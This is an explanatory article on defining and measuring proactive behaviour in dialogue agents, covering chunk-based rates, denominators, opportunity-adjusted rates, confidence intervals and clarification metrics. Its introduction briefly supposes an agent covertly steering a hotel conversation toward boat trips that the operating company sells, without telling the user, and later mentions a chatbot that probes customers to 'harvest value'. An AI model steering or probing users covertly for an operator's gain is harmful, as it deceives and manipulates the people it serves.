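# Measuring proactive behaviour in dialogue agents: clarification, preference elicitation and target-guided conversation

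## What counts as proactive behaviour in a dialogue agent?

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, such as a chatbot or a voice assistant. It mostly answers users. Researchers call it proactive when it also takes the initiative, and much of their work concerns three ways of doing so: asking for clarification, eliciting the user's preferences, and guiding the conversation towards a target.

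Suppose a user asks, "Can you find me a good hotel in Cambridge?" without saying whether they mean Cambridge in England or in Massachusetts. A passive agent might guess England and name a hotel near King's College. A proactive agent might instead ask which city the user means, which is a clarification question. It might ask whether price matters more than being near the centre, which is preference elicitation. Or it might name the hotel, mention that guests often hire a boat on the river, and steer the conversation towards boat trips over the next few messages because the company that runs the agent sells them. This is target-guided conversation, and the agent can do it without telling the user that it has a target.

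### The definition and where it came from

*A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023) defines proactivity as the ability to "create or control the conversation by taking the initiative" while anticipating the effects on the agent itself or on the user, rather than only responding passively. The paper takes this idea from the dictionary and from research on organisations, in particular a 2008 article by Adam Grant and Susan Ashford on proactivity at work.

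The term "proactive" has a stricter meaning in its original setting, research on employees. *Who is proactive and why?* (2013), a book chapter, gives proactive behaviour three elements: it focuses on the future, it aims to change the situation, and the employee starts it without instructions from a supervisor. Dialogue research has mostly kept the last element, self-initiation, and treats a clarifying question such as "Which Cambridge?" as a textbook case of proactive behaviour. A travel clerk who asks this before booking is being careful, but few managers would call the clerk proactive, because the question has no long-term focus and changes only what the clerk knows.

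Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, object to this narrowing. They argue that research and practice often focus on the surface of system initiation, such as suggestions and prompts, and neglect the abilities that would make it effective. The objection seems fair, but there is a practical reason to focus on initiation, because anyone can see in a transcript who took the initiative, whereas any anticipation happens inside the agent. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents*, base the whole distinction between proactive and reactive (the other common word for passive) systems on who takes the initiative.

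The party with the initiative decides where the conversation goes next. Initiative is usually observed turn by turn, where a turn is one uninterrupted message by one party. In a passive turn the agent only answers or acknowledges the user's last message, while in a proactive turn it makes some further move of its own. A passive turn can be the best reply, as it would have been if the user had written "Cambridge, Massachusetts, under $200, this Friday".

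Deng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues*, write the difference down as two ways of instructing a language model. Under ordinary prompting the model produces a response $r$ from the task background $D$ and the conversation so far, $C$:

$$p(r \mid D, C)$$

Under what they call proactive prompting, the model also receives a set $A$ of possible dialogue acts. It picks one act $a$ and then writes a response to match:

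$$p(a, r \mid D, C, A)$$

For an ambiguous question, $A$ can be as small as two options, asking for clarification or answering directly. A further version has the model write out its reasoning before it chooses. In the ordinary set-up, the model is not given these options, and in the paper's example it guesses, as the agent did with King's College.

Turns are hard to define when an agent can choose when to speak. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes an agent that sees a message at 14:00, stays silent, and reconsiders at 14:20 before sending its first reply. The same agent may answer several user messages with several replies that don't correspond one to one, or start a new exchange after both sides have said goodbye. In group conversations, the setting of *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), the agent has to decide whether to speak at all at a given moment. Tests of dialogue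 agents mostly avoid these difficulties by giving the agent a turn after every user message, so it only has to decide what to do with that turn.

Two more terms come up in nearly every such test. A simulated user is a language model that plays the user, often with information that the agent has to ask for. A model judge is a language model that labels or scores another model's responses. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) uses both to study a customer-service chatbot that probes customers for information while handling their queries. The researchers trained the chatbot against 600 simulated users, all running on GPT-4o, with different queries and instructions on how to behave. A model from Google's Gemini family and human raters then judged how naturally the probes fitted into the conversation.

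### Three behaviours and what lies behind each

The clearest way to tell the three behaviours apart is to ask what the agent is missing, or what it is after.

An agent seeks clarification when it can't tell what the user's request means. The survey by Deng and colleagues divides this into two steps. The agent first decides whether the query is ambiguous and, if it is, asks a question to resolve the ambiguity.

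In preference elicitation, the agent understands the request but asks questions to learn what the user would like. The survey's example is "Which brand of laptop do you prefer?", which helps the agent choose among the thousands of laptops that fit the request. Researchers usually frame the task as predicting which attribute of the item (brand, price, size) to ask about next.

In target-guided conversation, the agent steers the discussion toward a target that the user does not know, which may be a keyword, a named entity or a conversational goal. It may do this even when it needs no information from the user. The conversation starts on an arbitrary topic, and the agent has several turns to reach the target. Deng and colleagues give the example of a conversation that moves from music to K-pop to the K-pop group Blackpink. They require each transition to be smooth and the conversation to reach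 its target. These requirements conflict because mentioning Blackpink immediately would reach the target fastest but make the transition abrupt.

Some researchers consider this last behaviour central. *Proactive Human-Machine Conversation with Explicit Conversation Goals* (2019) equates proactive conversation with the ability to lead, and describes earlier systems, such as restaurant-booking agents that ask about missing or ambiguous details, as limited to specific scenarios.

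Clarification and preference elicitation overlap. If the agent asks whether "good" in the hotel request means quiet or central, it is both clarifying the request and finding out what the user likes. One workable test is whether the user already had the answer in mind when writing. Someone who asks about Cambridge knows which Cambridge they mean, but someone who asks for a good hotel may never have weighed quiet against central until the agent raised it. However, a labeller can only guess at what the user had in mind. Deng and colleagues put both behaviours under information-seeking dialogue and describe both as ways for the agent to remove uncertainty. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a single action, "ask", for questions about goals, evidence, preferences and permission. A measure that reports clarification and preference elicitation separately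 needs a written rule for questions like the one about "good", or its two figures will partly depend on who did the labelling.

An agent can also ask questions to pursue a target, and the form of a question does not show who wants the answer. The probing chatbot described above asks customers questions that may look just like preference elicitation, but the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "harvesting value from conversation".

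### The behaviours outside the three

The three behaviours are a selection. The taxonomy in the 2023 survey has six, two for each of three kinds of dialogue.

| Kind of dialogue | Proactive behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-domain (talk with no set task) | Target-guided | Leading the talk from music to Blackpink |
| Open-domain | Prosocial | Responding to a user who intends to cheat by steering the talk towards social norms |
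| Task-oriented | Non-collaborative | Bargaining over a price, or persuading the user to give to charity |
| Task-oriented | Enriched | Adding useful information or small talk that the user did not request |
| Information-seeking | Clarification | Asking which of two meanings the user intends |
| Information-seeking | Preference elicitation | Asking which brand of laptop the user prefers |

In non-collaborative dialogue, the agent and the user have competing goals but still need to reach an agreement. As in target-guided conversation, the agent pursues its own aim, but here the user has reason to resist.

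Other papers list different behaviours. The 2023 prompting study, which shares several authors with the survey, tested clarification, target-guided dialogue and non-collaborative dialogue, but not preference elicitation. *Bridging the Gap* (Meng, Tonolini and colleagues, 2025) counts seven kinds of proactive response: clarifying questions, preference elicitation, persuasion, steering towards a target, recommending items, suggesting follow-up questions and providing additional information. The paper itself studies search systems that follow a conversation between people and fetch documents without any query. In its example, one of two people discussing pancakes mentions a "Staffs oatcake", and the system brings up a page explaining what that is. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes a line of work that involves little conversation and in which proactivity means pursuing goals autonomously,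 as when a software agent finds a bug and writes the patch.

Two papers can both report a "proactivity" score without measuring any of the same behaviour. For example, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compares alignment methods, which are ways of training a language model to behave as people want, and scores proactivity as one of five qualities. It cites the 2023 survey and, much like the survey, describes a proactive system as one that takes the initiative and guides the conversation. But its proactivity score measures how models refuse harmful requests. A model judge assessed whether each refusal came with an ethically sound alternative or some guidance. A bare "I can't help with shoplifting" should score lower than a refusal that also offers advice on protecting a shop from theft.

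This has some precedent, since it is close to prosocial dialogue in the survey's taxonomy. But Janiak and colleagues calculated the score only on harmful requests, so a model could rank first without asking a single clarification question, and the test would not include the Cambridge request.

The definition also shifts within the paper. Under the judge's written criteria, a response is worse if it doesn't mention the consequences of the harmful act, doesn't mention how to counteract it, and gives harmful instructions. That is not quite the same as offering an alternative. The judge's prompt also includes three worked examples with proactivity labels, and one of them contradicts the definition. In that example, the reference answer only refuses to explain how to steal from a shop. The response under assessment adds a legal warning and an offer to explain how to protect a shop, but it is labelled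 "worse" for proactivity. The example also labels this longer response as more concise, so someone probably swapped the answers. The judge still agreed with human annotators on 84.8% of proactivity labels, which suggests that the error had limited effect.

### Cases that a measure has to rule in or out

Anyone who wants to count proactive responses has to decide about a handful of awkward cases first, and the published definitions give conflicting answers.

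Polite closing offers are the most common. In the evaluation by Janiak and colleagues, one reference answer is a refusal to give out a film star's home address that ends, "Is there anything else I can help you with?" This is formally initiative, because the agent asks an unprompted question and invites a new topic. But the sentence could follow any reply to any user, so if it counts, an agent can score on every turn by adding it to every message. The taxonomy in the survey by Deng and colleagues comes close to including such offers, because one of the datasets listed under enriched dialogue adds small talk such as "you're welcome", which they themselves describe as carrying little useful information. It seems better to exclude any offer unrelated to the current request.

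Unrequested facts are harder to classify. *Ericson* (2023), which describes a conversational search agent used by real Amazon Alexa users, treats an agent as proactive when it keeps the conversation going by suggesting topics close to the current one or reminding the user of them. By this definition, an agent is proactive if it gives a list of similar action films to a user who wants to talk about *Wonder Woman*. *Redefining Proactivity for Information Seeking Dialogue* (2024) likewise counts a response as proactive if it answers the question and adds a follow-up question or more information. With definitions this broad, labellers have to distinguish facts that meet a need the user implied from facts that only make the reply longer.

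Reminders divide the field too. Zargham and colleagues complain that people routinely label simple reminders and recommendations as proactive, although the mechanism behind them differs from that of a system which anticipates what a user is trying to do. Tang and colleagues offer a stricter rule that deals with this case. For them an intervention is proactive only if it meets four conditions:

- It introduces something that the user's instruction did not already entail, such as a new subgoal, a question or a choice of moment.
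- The agent was free to do otherwise, for instance to stay silent or simply finish the task.
- The agent chose on the basis of beliefs about the user's aims, the surroundings and the consequences.
- The purpose includes a benefit that the user endorses or shares.

A timer that the user set in advance does not count as proactive, even though the system speaks first, because the user chose the moment. A reminder that the agent itself decides to send can count. Under the last condition, steering the conversation towards the boat trips is not proactive service if only the company gains from it. The 2023 survey, however, treats leading a conversation towards goals "from the system side" as part of what a proactive dialogue system is for.

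Tang and colleagues count a clarification question as proactive only when asking changes what the agent does next and no protocol required the agent to ask. This rule is hard to apply because two of its conditions concern how the agent came to act. For example, a labeller who reads "Which Cambridge do you mean?" in a transcript cannot tell whether the model compared asking with answering or whether a booking script required the question for every user.

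## How is a rate of proactive responses calculated over chunks of conversation?

A rate of proactive responses is a fraction. The top of it depends on what counts as proactive, and the bottom depends on the unit the researcher counts. That unit may be a single response, as in *Redefining Proactivity for Information Seeking Dialogue*, or a whole conversation, or something in between. The unit in between is the chunk, a stretch of consecutive turns that a labeller judges as a whole. The calculation has three steps:

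1. Cut each transcript into chunks.
2. Label each chunk 1 if it contains a proactive response by the agent, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Add up the labels and divide by the number of chunks.

For $M$ chunks $C_1, \dots, C_M$, with $I(C_m)$ standing for the label of chunk $m$, this is

$$\text{chunk rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} I(C_m)$$

If six chunks out of 20 are positive, the rate is 30%.

A labeller who sees only one message will often miss an agent steering the conversation towards a target, because this takes several turns to become visible in the dialogue. Labelling each chunk once also costs less than labelling every turn, which matters when a commercial model does the labelling. However, chunk labels lose detail, because a chunk with one clarification question and a chunk with four both count as 1.

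### A published chunk rate

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) use this formula in *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*. They studied which features of role-playing chatbots, which play a character for the user to talk to, bring users back. They picked 53 pairs of models from Joyland AI, a public role-play platform. In each pair, one model had clearly kept more of its users than the other. They drew 1,000 conversations from each model and cut them into consecutive five-turn slices. Because GPT-4 was expensive to call, they had it label only 100 randomly chosen slices for each feature it judged.

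For proactivity, GPT-4 must return true or false, a type and an explanation. The types are the three behaviours from the survey by Deng and colleagues: clarification, preference elicitation and target-guided dialogue. The prompt describes the last as dialogue in which the assistant "actively creates or controls the conversation", with no mention of a target. That is close to the survey's definition of proactivity as a whole, so a character who announces that there is a dragon at the door could qualify.

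The paper plots the models' proactivity scores on an axis marked at 0.2 and 0.4, so a typical model was probably proactive in between 20% and 40% of its slices. The models that kept more users did not score significantly higher or lower than the others. Each model's score is a rough estimate. With 100 slices and a true rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, even if the slices are independent.

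How to interpret the score also depends on what counts as a turn. The paper uses "turn" and "utterance" more or less interchangeably, so a five-turn slice probably holds five messages, only two or three of them from the agent. If a turn meant a message from each side, a slice would hold five agent messages, and the same score would indicate a much less proactive agent.

### Where to cut

Cutting after a fixed number of turns is the easiest rule to repeat, since it needs no judgement. But if that number is odd and the two sides alternate, the number of agent messages changes from one slice to the next. If the agent speaks first, five-message slices alternate between three agent messages and two. Each slice with three also begins with an agent message, and except in the first slice, the user message that prompted it is in the previous slice.

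If a chunk begins just after a request, the labeller cannot see the request and may mistake the answer for a proactive response. In *Last Utterance Proactivity Prediction in Task-oriented Dialogues*, Brenna and Magnini gave GPT-4o four-turn snippets and asked whether the last utterance was proactive, meaning that it offered useful information nobody had requested. On 50 snippets from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels, the model was right 80% of the time. When the researchers deleted the text of the utterance that had triggered the last one, accuracy fell to 66%, and the number of ordinary replies that the model labelled proactive rose from two to eight out of 25. A sensible precaution is to show the labeller a few turns from before the chunk but score only the turns inside it.

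Snippets like these can't be used to estimate a rate of proactive responses. Brenna and Magnini chose equal numbers of proactive and non-proactive endings, so the rate over their snippets would be 50% by design, although they put the share of non-proactive utterances in ordinary task dialogues at about 85%.

Another option is to divide every conversation into the same number of parts. Brenna, Jezek and Magnini did this in *Toward Proactive Dialogic AI Agents*, using the 151 dialogues between people from which the snippets came. They split each dialogue into fifths and found that about 15% of turns were proactive in the first fifth, around 30% in the middle and 10% in the last. Greetings and goodbyes leave little room for volunteering anything. So a researcher who samples only the openings of long conversations will get a lower rate than one who samples the middle. Short conversations, which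 are mostly greeting and goodbye, may also lower the rate.

Speech researchers often divide conversation by time. *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (2026) gives each 40-millisecond chunk of audio one label, such as an interruption or a backchannel (a short "mm-hm" while the other person talks). Chunks this short are useful for teaching a system when to start speaking, but the number of chunks is a poor denominator for a rate of proactive responses. A minute of audio has 1,500 chunks, so an agent that took the initiative once a minute would score 0.07%. The labels are so sparse that the researchers extend each one backwards from the moment speech begins before they train on it.

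People switch tasks before finishing them, which complicates dividing a conversation by task, even though that division seems natural for an agent that books things. In *ATOD*, Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 synthetic dialogues, averaging 6.5 goals and 26.6 turns, in which users suspend goals and return to them later. If a user starts booking a hotel, asks about the weather and then goes back to the hotel, the hotel task is in two pieces. The researcher can count these as one chunk or two, and the choice changes the rate's denominator.

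If chunks are divided by topic, a labeller has to decide where each topic ends. The denominator of the rate also depends on the agent's proactivity, because each time the agent successfully steers the conversation to a new topic, it adds a chunk.

Evaluators can also cut only around moments of interest. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes a speech agent that joins group conversations about a research paper, cuts around events planted in the conversation, such as a question or a claim. The judge sees the transcript from two turns before the event to five turns after it, with the agent's intervention marked. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) cuts a continuous record of a person's behaviour into candidate moments when an assistant could step in or stay silent. Both papers use the opportunity as the unit, which has large advantages, but neither approach gives the rate for the whole conversation.

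### Cutting by who is in control

Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, cut conversations wherever control passes from one speaker to the other. They took their rules from Whittaker and Stenton, in *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues*, a study of four dialogues which found that the type of utterance predicted shifts of control, while cue words did not. A labeller sorts each utterance into one of four types and then reads off the controller:

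| Utterance | Who has control |
|---|---|
| Assertion | The speaker, unless it answers a question |
| Command | The speaker |
| Question | The speaker, unless it responds to a question or a command |
| Prompt, such as "yeah" or "okay" | The hearer |

Walker and Whittaker applied the rules to 1,862 turns from a radio phone-in about personal finance, software support calls, and sessions in which an expert guided an apprentice, by telephone or keyboard, through building a plastic water pump. Control switched between speakers about every 7.5 turns in the finance calls and every 8 in the support calls. The expert controlled 60% of turns in the finance calls, 51% in the support calls, and 91% in both the telephone and keyboard pump sessions.

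These figures are better given as percentages of turns, because a rate over control segments would be near 50% for both the pump expert and the radio host. A new segment starts only when control changes, so two speakers alternate and each controls half of the segments, give or take one. Walker and Whittaker later nest brief interruptions inside the surrounding segment, which makes the alternation less strict. A useful rate over control segments would need to weight them by length or account for how each one began.

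Walker and Whittaker also did the latter. The speaker in control may give it up with a prompt such as "okay", or signal that they have finished by repeating or summarising something. The listener may also take control by interrupting. Interruptions made up 38% of shifts of control in the finance calls and 36% in the support calls. An agent that interrupts to take control is proactive in a way that an agent handed control by the user's "okay" is not.

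The rules don't make clear who has control during clarification. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Cambridge and the agent replies, "Which Cambridge?" Read literally, the rules leave control with the user, because the agent answered a question with a question. But the paper also lists clarification exchanges among the interruptions that let a listener take control. A modern study using these rules would have to choose between the two readings before counting responses.

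### How the scoring rule and the chunk length change the figure

After cutting the conversation into chunks, the researcher needs a rule for combining the agent turns in each chunk into one score. In the formula above, a chunk is positive if any of its agent turns is proactive. The rule could instead require most of the agent turns to be proactive, or the score could be the number of proactive turns.

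These rules respond to chunk length in different ways. Suppose that each agent turn is proactive with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that one turn is passive is $1-p$, and the chance that all $k$ agent turns in a chunk are passive is $(1-p)^k$. So the chance that the chunk contains at least one proactive turn is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The following table gives the results for an agent that is proactive in one turn out of ten.

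| Agent turns per chunk | Positive if any turn is proactive | Positive if most turns are proactive | Average number of proactive turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.01% | 1.0 |

The agent is the same in every row, yet it looks fairly proactive in long chunks under the "any" rule and almost completely passive under the majority rule. Only the count is easy to correct, since dividing it by the number of agent turns recovers the 10% rate.

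Solving the formula for $p$ gives $p = 1-(1-R)^{1/k}$, where $R$ is the chunk rate. An agent that scored 30% on the slices that Zhang, Lu and colleagues used would be proactive in about 7% of its turns if a slice holds five exchanges. If a slice holds five messages, or two and a half agent turns on average, the figure would be about 13%.

These calculations assume for convenience that turns are independent, which is probably false. A confused user may prompt several clarification questions in a row, while an agent that has just asked a question may be less likely to ask another. If every chunk is either entirely proactive or entirely passive, the chunk rate equals $p$ whatever the chunk length. If proactive turns are spread as evenly as possible across chunks, the rate rises to $kp$, up to a maximum of 100%. An agent that is proactive in 10% of its turns can therefore have a chunk rate anywhere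 from 10% to 50% with five agent turns per chunk, and from 10% to 100% with ten.

Brenna and colleagues labelled over 6,000 utterances in 2,855 turns of conversation between people, a little more than two utterances per turn. About 15% of utterances were proactive, and 20% of turns contained at least one proactive utterance. If every turn had two independent utterances, the formula would predict 28%. Uneven turn lengths must explain some of the gap, but it also suggests that people's proactive remarks tend to cluster. The share of proactive turns ranged from 11% in MultiWOZ to 36% in a set of Italian WhatsApp chats, and it was higher where turns were longer. At least part of that link may be arithmetic, because a longer turn has more chances to contain a proactive utterance.

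When the chunk is a whole conversation, the "any" rule stops distinguishing between agents. In *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2025), 12 graduate students used a coaching chatbot that opened a conversation with each of them every morning and evening for two weeks. The chatbot scores 100% across all 336 conversations because opening a conversation already counts as proactive. *Amulet* (2025), a study of language models as judges of long conversations, uses two units. It measures the share of consecutive turns between which a speaker switches kinds of act, for example from asking to answering, and the share of conversations with at least one such switch.

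The definition of the label can affect the rate even more than the length of the chunk. In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, Chu-Carroll and Brown gave each turn two labels in a set of dialogues where a "manager" and a "system" planned rail shipments. A speaker has dialogue initiative when they take the lead in the discussion, for instance by pointing out that a plan won't work, and task initiative when they propose what to do. An adviser who tells a student "You can't take that course, you haven't done the prerequisite" has only dialogue initiative. If the adviser then recommends another course, they have both. In the rail dialogues, the system held dialogue initiative in about 30% of turns but task initiative in only about 4%, so the rate differs more than sevenfold depending on which label is counted.

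### Allowing for opportunity

An agent can only clarify a request that needs clarifying. Imagine one that asks a question on 90% of ambiguous requests and on 5% of clear ones. On a test where a tenth of the requests are ambiguous, its overall rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 13.5\%$$

If half of the requests are ambiguous, the rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 47.5\%$$

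The score has more than tripled, although the agent has not changed. On the first test, an agent that asks at random on 13.5% of requests would get the same score, even if it could not tell ambiguous requests from clear ones.

In general, let $a$ be the share of units that are opportunities, meaning points at which a proactive response would be appropriate. Let $h$ be the share of opportunities that the agent takes, and $f$ the share of other units in which it is proactive anyway. The overall rate is

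$$R = a\,h + (1-a)\,f$$

One number, $R$, can't reveal both $h$ and $f$. To get them, the researcher has to split the denominator:

$$h = \frac{\text{opportunities with a proactive response}}{\text{all opportunities}} \qquad f = \frac{\text{other units with a proactive response}}{\text{all other units}}$$

In the example these are 90% and 5% on both tests, because neither depends on $a$. They can still differ between tests for other reasons. For instance, $h$ will be higher on a set of obvious ambiguities than on a set of subtle ones.

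Several benchmarks report rates of this kind. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives separate ask rates for vague and complete versions of the same requests. *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) measures a voice agent's recall when there is a reason to speak and its false positive rate when there isn't. *ProactBench* (2026) scores replies as pass, partial or fail at set types of trigger. In each case somebody has decided where the opportunities for a proactive response are, which is easiest when the test is built around them. In ordinary transcripts, a person or a model has to label them, preferably without seeing the agent's reply, because a good question can make a request look ambiguous in hindsight.

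When GPT-4 judged empathy in the role-play study, it scored a slice 1 if the reply to a user's emotion was empathetic, −1 if it was unempathetic, and 0 if the user showed no emotion. Proactivity had no such neutral score, so a slice in which the user was happily telling a story, with nothing to clarify, counted as passive, just as a missed opportunity did.

Chunks make it harder to calculate the two conditional rates. Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request at the start of a chunk. The agent guesses wrongly, then two turns later asks a needless question about something else. The chunk contains an opportunity and a proactive response, so it counts as a success under the "any" rule. To avoid this error, evaluators can match each response to the opportunity it answers, as *Jarvis* does when it marks the intervention that belongs to an event. Long chunks can also push the rate so high that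 a better agent has little room to score higher. With five requests per chunk and the agent described above, the chunk rate is 52% when a tenth of requests are ambiguous and 96% when half are, assuming independence.

### Counting only the proactive responses

Some measures put the proactive responses themselves in the denominator. The clearest case is Proactivity Effectiveness, one of the metrics in *ATOD*. The evaluation flags a response as proactive if it refers to a goal that is not in the user's current turn but is in the record of goals so far, such as a reminder about an unfinished booking. A model judge then makes two yes-or-no decisions about each flagged response $p_t$. It decides whether the response is grounded, meaning that the context supports it ($g_t$), and whether it is beneficial, meaning that it advances an unresolved goal without repeating something ($h_t$). With $\mathcal{P}$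 as the set of flagged responses,

$$PE = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p_t \in \mathcal{P}} g_t\,h_t$$

Multiplying the scores for grounding and benefit gives a response credit only if it passes both. A reminder about a real booking that the user has already confirmed twice is grounded but not beneficial, so it scores 0.

This measures the quality of proactive responses, not how often the agent takes the initiative. An agent that offers one excellent reminder in a thousand dialogues scores 100%, and one that never offers any has no score because the denominator is zero. The flag also excludes the most common clarification questions. For example, "Which Cambridge?" concerns the goal in the user's current turn, so it would not be included in $\mathcal{P}$.

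Dividing by the number of proactive responses does not remove the effect of opportunity. For the agent in the earlier example, the share of questions that fall on ambiguous requests is $ah/R$, which is 67% when a tenth of requests are ambiguous ($0.09/0.135$) and 95% when half are ($0.45/0.475$). The same agent will therefore look more judicious on a test with a higher proportion of ambiguous requests.

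Janiak and colleagues restrict the denominator in a similar way. They normalise their proactivity score by the rate at which the model correctly refuses harmful requests, so the score covers only the refusals. A model that complies with half of the harmful requests can score as high as one that refuses them all if its refusals are equally helpful.

### How precise the rate is

Chunks from one conversation share a user, a subject and often a mood, so if the first chunk contains a proactive response, the second is more likely to contain one too. The usual formula for a margin of error treats chunks as independent, so the interval it gives is too narrow.

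The size of the problem depends on the number of chunks per conversation, $m$, and on the correlation $\rho$ between the labels of two chunks from the same conversation. When all conversations have the same number of chunks, the variance of the rate grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Suppose a researcher has 50 conversations of ten chunks each, and 41% of the 500 chunks are positive. Treating the chunks as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large, so the 500 chunks give only as much precision as about 179 independent ones, and the margin is 7.2 points. A six-point difference from a fixed benchmark would look significant in the first calculation but not in the second.

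A simple remedy is to resample whole conversations, a form of what statisticians call the bootstrap:

1. From the $N$ conversations, draw $N$ at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every chunk of each conversation drawn, and calculate the chunk rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

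Resampling whole conversations keeps each conversation's chunks together, so the spread of the results reflects how much conversations differ. *ProactBench* calculates its intervals from 10,000 resamples of individual items. This is appropriate if every item comes from a different conversation, but it would understate the uncertainty if several came from the same one. If two agents face the same scenarios, the researcher should resample scenarios and keep both agents' conversations for each, so that an unusually hard scenario affects both agents' results.

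Sometimes even the conversation is too small a unit. The 336 conversations with the coaching chatbot came from only 12 people, and someone who is talkative one morning tends to be talkative on others. Abbas and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model that gives each participant their own baseline. A researcher using the bootstrap would resample participants rather than conversations, but with only 12 participants the confidence interval would be rough.

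A related choice is whether to pool the chunks or average over conversations. If one conversation has four positive chunks out of 20 and another has two out of two, the pooled rate is 6 out of 22, or 27%. Averaging the two conversations' rates, 20% and 100%, gives 60%. The pooled rate describes the typical chunk, and the average describes the typical conversation. Abbas and colleagues averaged over conversations when they measured what users did in their messages. They give two figures for the share of messages in which users made plans, 21.5% and 23.5%, and the two methods could produce a gap of that size.

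The choice matters most when conversations vary greatly in length. In the role-play data, each side sent about 11 messages in an average conversation, but some conversations ran to thousands of turns. A thousand average conversations yield roughly 4,600 five-message slices. If Zhang, Lu and colleagues sampled slices uniformly from such a pool, a single 2,000-message conversation would supply about 9% of them, and one user would noticeably affect the model's score.

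### What published measures divide by

The nine measures below all concern some form of initiative, and several have "rate" in their names. Three divide by the total number of turns, and the other six each use a different denominator.

| Source | What goes on top | What it is divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | Slices with a proactive response | Sampled five-turn slices |
| Brenna and colleagues | Turns with any proactive utterance | All turns |
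| Walker and Whittaker | Turns that the expert controls | All turns |
| Chu-Carroll and Brown | Turns in which the system has the initiative | All turns, once for each kind of initiative |
| Zhang, Bao and colleagues | Requests that the model answers with a question | Vague and complete requests, separately |
| *From Reactive to Proactive* | Cases in which the agent steps in | Cases with a trigger and cases without, separately |
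| Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues | Grounded and beneficial proactive responses | Responses flagged as proactive |
| *Towards Proactive Information Probing* | Probes that the user rejects or ignores | All probes |
| Janiak and colleagues | Refusals with an alternative or guidance | Correct refusals |

A proactive response "rate" can be greater than 1. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that read images ask for a better view. Its "proactive suggestion rate" is the average number of requests for help per sample, and one model reached 2.2 on one of the datasets.

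For somebody else to reproduce a chunk rate, a paper has to state at least the following:

- Whether a turn is a single message or an exchange, and how many agent turns a chunk contains.
- The rule for cutting, including what happens to leftover turns at the end of a conversation and whether chunks can overlap.
- The written definition of a proactive response, with rulings on borderline cases such as closing offers.
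- Whether one proactive turn is enough to make a chunk positive.
- Who or what did the labelling, with the full prompt if it was a model, and how much of the conversation before the chunk the labeller saw.
- The share of units that were opportunities, how the researchers identified them, and the rate in each group.
- How the researchers sampled conversations and chunks, and whether they balanced the sample.
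- The raw counts of positive chunks, chunks, conversations and users, along with the method of averaging and the unit they resampled for the interval.

The most useful addition to a published rate would be the label for each turn, along with its conversation number. Readers can use these to recalculate the rate for any chunk length and scoring rule.

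## How is asking for clarification measured?

Researchers score the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question, because an agent can be good at one and bad at the other. An agent that replied "Could you tell me more?" to every message would never miss an ambiguous request, but it would also question people whose requests were clear, and it might learn little from their answers.

### Whether to ask

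To score the decision, researchers need requests that somebody has labelled as needing a question or not. Recall is the share of requests needing a question on which the agent asks ($h$ in the notation above), and precision is the share of the agent's questions that fall on such requests ($ah/R$). The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

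Like precision, F1 rises with the share of ambiguous requests. The agent in the earlier example has an F1 of 77% when a tenth of requests are ambiguous and 92% when half are. The share affects F1 even more for an agent that always asks. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses one dataset of questions about financial tables, in which 16% are ambiguous, and one of general-knowledge questions, in which 79% are. An agent that always asks would have an F1 of 28% on the financial questions and 88% on the general ones.

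Li and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the ask rate, the share of requests to which the agent replies with a question, separately for ambiguous and clear requests. The ask rate still depends on whether a study counts requests or sessions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of agents that work through long office tasks, counts a session once however many questions the agent asks in it. GPT-5.2 asked 89 questions over 100 sessions, but its ask rate was 52%.

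### What to ask

The easiest way to score a question is to compare its wording with a question that a person wrote. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Abg-CoQA* with BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. They also had a second person write a question for each ambiguous item, and these questions scored only 21.9 out of 100 when compared with the first person's. A low score may therefore just mean that the agent asked a different good question.

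Ratings avoid this problem, but they depend on the rater. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 score questions from 0 to 5, and its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human scores.

A third approach looks at what the answer to the question is worth. Li and colleagues measure how much the user's reply $u$ raises the probability that a fixed language model gives to the correct answer $y^*$, given the rest of the conversation $c$:

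$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^* \mid c, u) - \log P(y^* \mid c)$$

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. This measure needs no reference question, but a good question gets no credit if the user doesn't answer it or if the fixed model could already predict the answer.

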